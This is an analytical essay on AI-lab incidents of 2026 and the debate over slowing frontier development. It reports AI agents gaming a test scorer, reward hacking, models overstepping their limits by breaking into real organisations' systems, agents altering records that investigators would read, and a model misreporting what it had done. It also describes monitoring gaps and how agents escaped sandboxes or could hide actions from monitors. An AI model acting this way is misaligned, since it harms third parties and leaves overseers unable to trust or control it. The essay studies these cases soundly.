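The test, ExploitGym, contained many tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they then expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the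 scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high reward.

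OpenAI already used automatic monitors that might have stopped the attack. They looked for misconduct in the reasoning that models write out as they work, and covered many of the company's large training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight. OpenAI also found that running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure.

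Staff missed several warnings as well. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, Axios reports, a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but those on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the system they were using, and had rebuilt the system by 8 July. The people in charge of the repair didn't know what the message board meant, and the agents had a new one that same day.

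So OpenAI left out a precaution that it already used elsewhere and that would probably have prevented or limited the harm. To blame competition, critics would also need evidence of why OpenAI left it out.

### Anthropic's breaches and other cases

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, and neither company noticed.

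In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, an internal research model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

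Anthropic argued that these cases were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The false instructions support that view, and no model had to break out of its environment. But in all four test runs of the first case, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Although the configuration error explains how the models reached these organisations, it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 kept going.

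Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while it was collecting records for an outside review by METR. Anthropic later explained that the case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it because Anthropic hadn't realised that those tests also had internet access.

Axios reports that Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident in a test by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in Anthropic's tests the access was a mistake.

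OpenAI's agents may have attacked another organisation before Hugging Face. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that, according to outside researchers, the agents attacked RubyGems, a public store of shared software, in May. The researchers said the agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to obtain users' credentials.

### Whether haste was a cause

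OpenAI blames misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards and poor escalation of warnings. Anthropic blames a configuration error, a misunderstanding and too little checking. Neither company names a deadline or a rival as a cause.

Neither company has said that it skipped a precaution to stay ahead of a competitor, but their silence is weak evidence that neither did. Both were planning to sell shares to the public, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the attack, so they had little reason to disclose such a decision.

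The outside investigators, who worked for METR and the research group Redwood, couldn't settle the question either. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment and focused on events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. To look for commercial pressure, investigators would have needed more information of that kind, and records of who decided to run the tests without monitors.

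Some facts are consistent with haste. OpenAI restarted the tests within days of opening the security incident, before the people responsible understood what had happened. Monitoring every test also takes computing power that a lab could use for training. After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring, tightened isolation and held back some training. It acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research", which the same precautions would also have caused before the attack.

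Other facts count against it. OpenAI didn't intend to sell the model that led the attack, so there was no release date to meet. Engineers who thought they had fixed an ordinary fault would also be likely to restart quickly. The case at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model can also surprise a tester with no product to sell, although the institute tests models from companies in the race.

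Internal schedules, requests for computing power and messages about the restart could show which explanation is right. If Alabama's subpoena covers these records, the state's attorney general may learn more than METR and Redwood could about whether the work was rushed.

### How the public found out

Frontier developers are supposed to be careful partly because people are watching them. The table gives dates for the cases whose discovery the companies have described.

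| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Three other breaches by Claude models | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents' first message board | From 12 May | Late May | 5 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

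Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

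After that, disclosure spread quickly. OpenAI acknowledged its part the day after finding the connection. Anthropic, which began its search two days later, named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason and encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews. Meta reported its own case in the following weeks. Amodei hopes a race to the top will lead labs to copy each other in this way, although here OpenAI set the example, and only after the victim had gone public.

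Outside attention was much less useful in finding the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the breaches. If Anthropic hadn't searched its own records, the public might never have heard of them. Outsiders did make the RubyGems attack public, on 11 September, about four months after it happened. Nobody in the table's four cases first learned of the problem from a regulator, a journalist or an investor.

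Outside review helped once it began. Anthropic found its fourth breach only because it was preparing records for METR. Wijk and colleagues corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and found that some agents had altered parts of the records that investigators would later read.

However, the investigators depended on OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Outsiders who can use only a company's own tools on the records it selects may overlook the same problems as the company.

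### Warnings from employees

Employees can see things outsiders can't, such as how managers weigh a safety test against a deadline. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), he also said they were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety.

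He could not be dismissed as an outsider, and he gave up money to speak out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him about the danger. In Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than people.

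Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he is sincere, but it doesn't make his prediction more accurate. Neither he nor Hubinger identified a specific test that Anthropic skipped to keep up with a competitor, so their statements are better evidence of what people inside the company fear than of what caused any incident.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and explained his reasons on 11 September. Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* reports that he had managed a team working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

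Benton's claim is broader than the claim that a rival's launch date led a developer to skip a test. A company under constant pressure might hire too few security engineers and monitor too few experiments, even in a month with no deadline. There would be no record of it skipping a precaution because of a rival, since nobody would have proposed the precaution. Benton's claim could therefore be true even if no incident ever met the strict test of a deadline, an omission and a harm. It is also harder to disprove. The best evidence would be a comparison of what similar companies spend on safety when competition is strong and when it is weak, but the companies don't publish enough to make one.

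Benton writes that it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic, his former employer, has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He thinks many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. This is the argument for careful developers leading in AI, applied to individual employees. Benton responded by joining METR to work on outside checks. He wants companies to report near-misses as well as incidents. A report on OpenAI's June alert, for example, might have led someone to stop the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face.

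Resignations are an unreliable form of scrutiny because companies influence who speaks. The Center for AI Policy described how, in 2024, former employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI released former employees from those terms after the terms became public. But staff with unvested shares still have a financial reason to stay, and people who resign lose access to the information that made them useful witnesses.

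Fortune notes that Anthropic had largely avoided such public criticism before Coxon resigned. That could mean its staff had less to complain about, felt able to complain internally, or trusted the company's intentions more than its conduct justified. The number of resignations isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Comparing cautious developers with the others

Anthropic's record over the summer was better than OpenAI's in several ways. Its models did less damage, and none had to break out of a closed test environment. The company looked for incidents that the victims hadn't reported, stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its search, and published what it found within a week. OpenAI ignored direct warnings for more than a month and learned about the attack after its victim did.

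But Anthropic was slower to find its own breaches. OpenAI took about a week to connect the attack to its agents, whereas Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases and about seven months to find the January case. Both companies had also made the mistake of testing dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off and without live monitoring that could have revealed the problem. Despite its reputation for caution, Anthropic had not set up such monitoring before an accident at a competitor showed why it was needed.

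The number of incidents each company reports depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic reported three breaches after searching about 141,000 records, and a fourth after adding a set of records it had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million records and found no more. A developer that never searched would report no incidents and would look safer than Anthropic if the two were compared by count.

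People also disagree about what to count as an incident. The Hugging Face attack is counted as one, though about 700 agents took part. Anthropic's first three breaches occurred in six runs but count as three because they affected three organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. They range from faked results to escapes from test environments, so the total mixes minor cheating with serious breaches. The OECD's incident monitor even has an entry for Coxon's departure, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although no AI system did anything.

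The two companies' incident rates are hard to compare because their agents worked under different conditions. Anthropic's first three cases came from six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's 700 attackers came from tens of thousands of agents, a much higher rate. But OpenAI's agents could persuade one another to join in, many had tasks that may have been impossible, and some could keep working for days. Either company's models might have behaved differently under the other's conditions.

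A fair comparison would run the same tests on several developers' models in the same secure environment, and record how soon each developer noticed trouble and what it did next. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has asked for enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues did not have that access for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

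## The attempt to slow development in autumn 2026

After the incidents of summer 2026, the heads of several leading labs said publicly that AI development should slow down. In one version of the argument for careful leadership, a developer gets ahead and then uses its lead to test, repair and wait. OpenAI and Anthropic now had a strong reason to do that, and each held back some of its work between July and November.

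### The employees' statement

In July, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them had signed by the end of the month. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. This danger comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

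The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Many signatories ran research at the companies concerned. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

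They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment and said that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Competitive pressure makes slowing down harder, but a company can still choose to do it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

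In June, Anthropic had explained why it would not pause alone. Quartz reports that the company thought a pause by one lab would only change who was in the lead. It believed a credible slowdown required several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Within six months, Anthropic had nevertheless delayed a training run on its own.

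### Amodei's plan of September

Amodei gave two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

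By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had, without halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
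2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and work out how to verify them. Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls in the meantime.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second would slow development most directly. The law firm Holland & Knight says the second step could take several forms, including limits on the computing power used in training, on the design of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI.

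Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day. Altman had already been considering a slowdown. Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 11 September that he had told all OpenAI staff that week that the company might slow its most advanced work and wanted others to do the same. He had also discussed the pace of AI with White House officials in July. Pachocki hoped that voluntary pauses would become normal until the industry had common safety limits. Some of OpenAI's restraint therefore came before Amodei's essay, so he can't take all the credit for it.

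Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right", did not commit his company to anything. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was the least enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In August, PYMNTS had contrasted Meta with OpenAI in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

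A company that waits only when its own model causes trouble will not slow down for a danger that comes from the speed of the whole field. This weakens Zuckerberg's view that each company can judge for itself when to wait, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei followed his plan with an outline for a law. Amodei called it an early outline based on five principles:

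1. Developers must assess the risks of the models they sell.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, must test the most capable models.
3. Embedded evaluators must have employee-like access.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement.
5. A developer may not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability until its safety and security have improved to match.

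The new element was Amodei's proposed speed limit, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compared the limit to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

A simple calculation shows how such a rule would work. Suppose a new model lets researchers work *k* times as fast as its predecessor did, and the developer must wait *w* days before using it. Researchers keep working with the old model in the meantime, so they lose only part of the time:

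days lost = w(1 − 1/k)

| Speed-up from the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 | 15 |
| 2 times | 7 | 45 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 81 |

The rule would therefore hold developers back only slightly while each model is a small improvement on the last, and more as improvement speeds up. It would also limit the number of model generations per year. Even if models could build their successors instantly, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly limit development.

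But somebody must decide which models trigger the wait. A developer might divide a large improvement into several small ones, each too small to count as "much more capable". To prevent this, the agency would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed the full wait, not just with the version before it.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that regulating labs with many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. His first point is good, because an agency that can block a model can also use that power for political ends. The second is weaker as an objection to the speed limit, which would restrict companies that already have frontier models and wouldn't affect most start-ups until they came close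 to the frontier.

In the part of the essay that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei also opposed any federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules in most areas or protect developers from lawsuits merely because they had complied with it. This was a marked change from the draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress the previous month, which Calvin had criticised for overriding parts of state law.

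### OpenAI's alternative

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They wanted the labs to agree on these standards.

OpenAI proposed to define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures over time.

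Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes difficulties with OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that cheated. Amodei wanted agencies with the power to block models, while OpenAI gave governments no specific role.

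Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick. It might not calm competition between labs, though. The race models suggest that a lab could hurry if the figures showed a close rival, but could find it easier to slow down if they showed a rival doing so. The figures would need to include models that companies have not yet released to be evidence of restraint.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

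The most important distinction is between stopping training, which delays new capabilities, and stopping a release, which delays only their sale. Reinforcement learning, in the table, is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.

| Developer and time | What it held back | Reason | Length or end |
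|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Attack on Hugging Face | Resumed in stages as each type of work met new controls |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | The same attack, and the hacking ability of the coming model, Astra | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause |
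| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Its own models' breaches | Several weeks |
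| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Security and alignment work, with no incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Detection of misuse not good enough | Until detection improves |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to develop later ones | Risk of recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each model |

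In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests to study its models and gather evidence that they were safe enough for the largest run, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and other work involving hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many of those workloads stayed paused while OpenAI upgraded their environments.

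OpenAI used the short September pause to look for faults by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, but they found no easy way to do so while hiding from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, so the work also helped outsiders.

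GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear example of caution. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that testers found the model less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Customers dislike both faults, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Although OpenAI gave up the product, it hoped to keep the underlying base model and train it further.

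Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is the best test of whether a leader will use its lead for caution, because no accident forced the delay. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says the company acted "proactively" and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number means little without information on how serious the problems were. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model.

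The delay went further than Anthropic's scaling policy required. Version 3 of the policy provides for a delay only when the company has a significant lead, and Amodei wrote in November that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale work was continuing despite the delay and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

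### What the companies released in the meantime

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its August and September pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's halt on releasing new frontier models therefore either began less than three weeks before Amodei announced it or did not cover those two models.

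According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed the same month, after The Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

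After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had a clear enough edge to reciprocate. He wanted it to release a small model and then hold back new Opus and Mythos models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its best models or another developer caught up with Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. By then Google had begun releasing Gemini 4, so one of his exceptions may have applied. Competition can easily end even a conditional promise to wait, because when a developer has several strong rivals, one of them is nearly always about to catch up.

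Google's releases during Anthropic's delay could fit the first stage of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the follower races to catch up. They are equally consistent with Google intending to keep racing after it catches up.

### How embedded evaluators work

Both essays depend on outsiders being able to see whether a company is keeping its promises. Anthropic gave the first evaluators access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

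METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can then object publicly, without revealing what it removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

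METR is the only organisation with this degree of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly.

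An evaluator's independence also depends on its finances. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially or operationally. That would exclude the usual arrangement in financial auditing, where the company pays its auditor. A nonprofit with other sources of income can meet this condition more easily than a business can. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture and needs to be paid for its work. If a levy on all frontier developers paid for the evaluators and a public body chose them, no evaluator would depend on one developer's goodwill.

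Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But the state sends those examiners and can act on their reports. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish but can't order the company to stop anything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises another objection: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotate them. Krell expects six people to miss a great deal because employee-level access gives them so many documents to read.

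The first results were still useful because they meant outsiders no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's own figures. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

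OpenAI has promised a similar scheme. METR and Redwood had already carried out a pilot review there, and in October they reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Evaluators can look for faults in one visit, but they have to stay to check repairs and promises.

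### Why antitrust law makes it hard to slow down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without hearing arguments about whether they did some good. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

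Holland & Knight explain why a pacing agreement might fall into the first group. If rival labs promise one another to develop better models more slowly, a court could see that as an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. A promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable would look much safer legally, but separate timetables leave each lab afraid of falling behind.

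Even the rule of reason might not help the labs much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), one of the cases Holland & Knight cite, engineers defended a professional rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't justify their rule by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

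Without a new law, each lab can still slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, because the Sherman Act's ban covers agreements between companies. Labs can also lobby the government together for a speed limit, and a developer can accept embedded evaluators without coordinating with anyone.

A conditional promise, in which a developer says it will slow down if its rival does, is riskier because it may look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. The law therefore discourages a commitment that, in the race models, is one of the most useful a developer can make to stop a race.

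The existing antitrust exemptions are narrow. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages. The act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' other research, which is the purpose of pacing. It also covers organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form such an organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. They could probably use it to write tests without antitrust liability, but not to agree on when each will train its next model.

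An antitrust exemption that let companies meaningfully slow development would have to cover agreements on the timing and scale of training and on waiting periods, as well as the exchange of information needed to check compliance. To stop companies from using it to disguise a cartel, it should exclude agreements on prices, pay and the division of customers, and require a public agency to approve each agreement and review it regularly. Protection from federal prosecutors alone wouldn't be enough, since states and private parties can also sue.

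Congress could avoid most of this by imposing the limit itself. Companies that obey the same statute haven't conspired with one another, so Amodei's mandatory waiting period wouldn't need an exemption. This is a good reason to prefer his proposal to OpenAI's agreement among labs.

### Restraint, marketing or too little to matter

Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's delay is worth much as evidence. Outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the plans behind it. Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to start and what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because a tool that finds faults in a training run can also make the next model more capable.

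The same article contains the best evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It listed its safety measures among the risks to the business because they could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A company that invents a delay in a prospectus can face legal trouble, and even Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed.

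The timing also counts against the view that the whole effort was marketing for the listing. Anthropic sold its shares on 19 November and Amodei published his essay on 30 November, too late to attract those buyers. Still, a reputation for responsibility helps a company with regulators and customers even after a listing. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to secure its weights, because a thief could copy its most valuable asset. This made the delay a smaller sacrifice than six weeks spent purely on other people's safety would have been.

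OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint. Most of them followed a failure that the company had to repair, and it could hardly keep training models that had just got out. OpenAI did say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but its new safety monitoring may slow development more than the pauses did. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring would increase the company's computing needs during development by 20%. If that applied to all its development and OpenAI couldn't buy more chips, monitoring would take about a sixth of its computing power for as long as the rule lasted. The two-week and 11-day pauses together lasted about 7% of a year, and neither stopped everything.

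Anthropic's six weeks were a real sacrifice for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind, as Amodei says, but they make much less difference to the speed of AI development. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it would now make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 104 weeks at the old pace. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. The frontier would slow by even less, because Google and OpenAI can keep advancing it while Anthropic waits.

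The employees who signed in July were therefore wrong if they meant that no company can slow down alone, but they were right about the pressure. Two companies did slow down, for days or weeks at a time, mostly after accidents. Before the autumn began, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

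Anthropic could make its own delay easier to verify by telling METR in advance what its security and alignment work must achieve before training starts, and letting METR publish whether the work met those goals. The company will be under more pressure in January than it was in November, because it will have seen what its rivals built while it waited. Extending the delay while a competitor was visibly ahead would be much stronger evidence of caution than the first six weeks of waiting were.

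## Anthropic's stock market listing and the influence of investors

If Anthropic extends its delay in January, its new shareholders will bear part of the cost. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors can make a developer more careful by demanding information about its risks and selling its shares when a failure costs money. But they can also press it to grow, which gives it a reason to release models sooner.

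### What Anthropic disclosed

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warned that its models might improve faster than it could develop safeguards, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its business. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the damage from a catastrophe might be too great for Anthropic to insure against.

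NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. Anthropic also says it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

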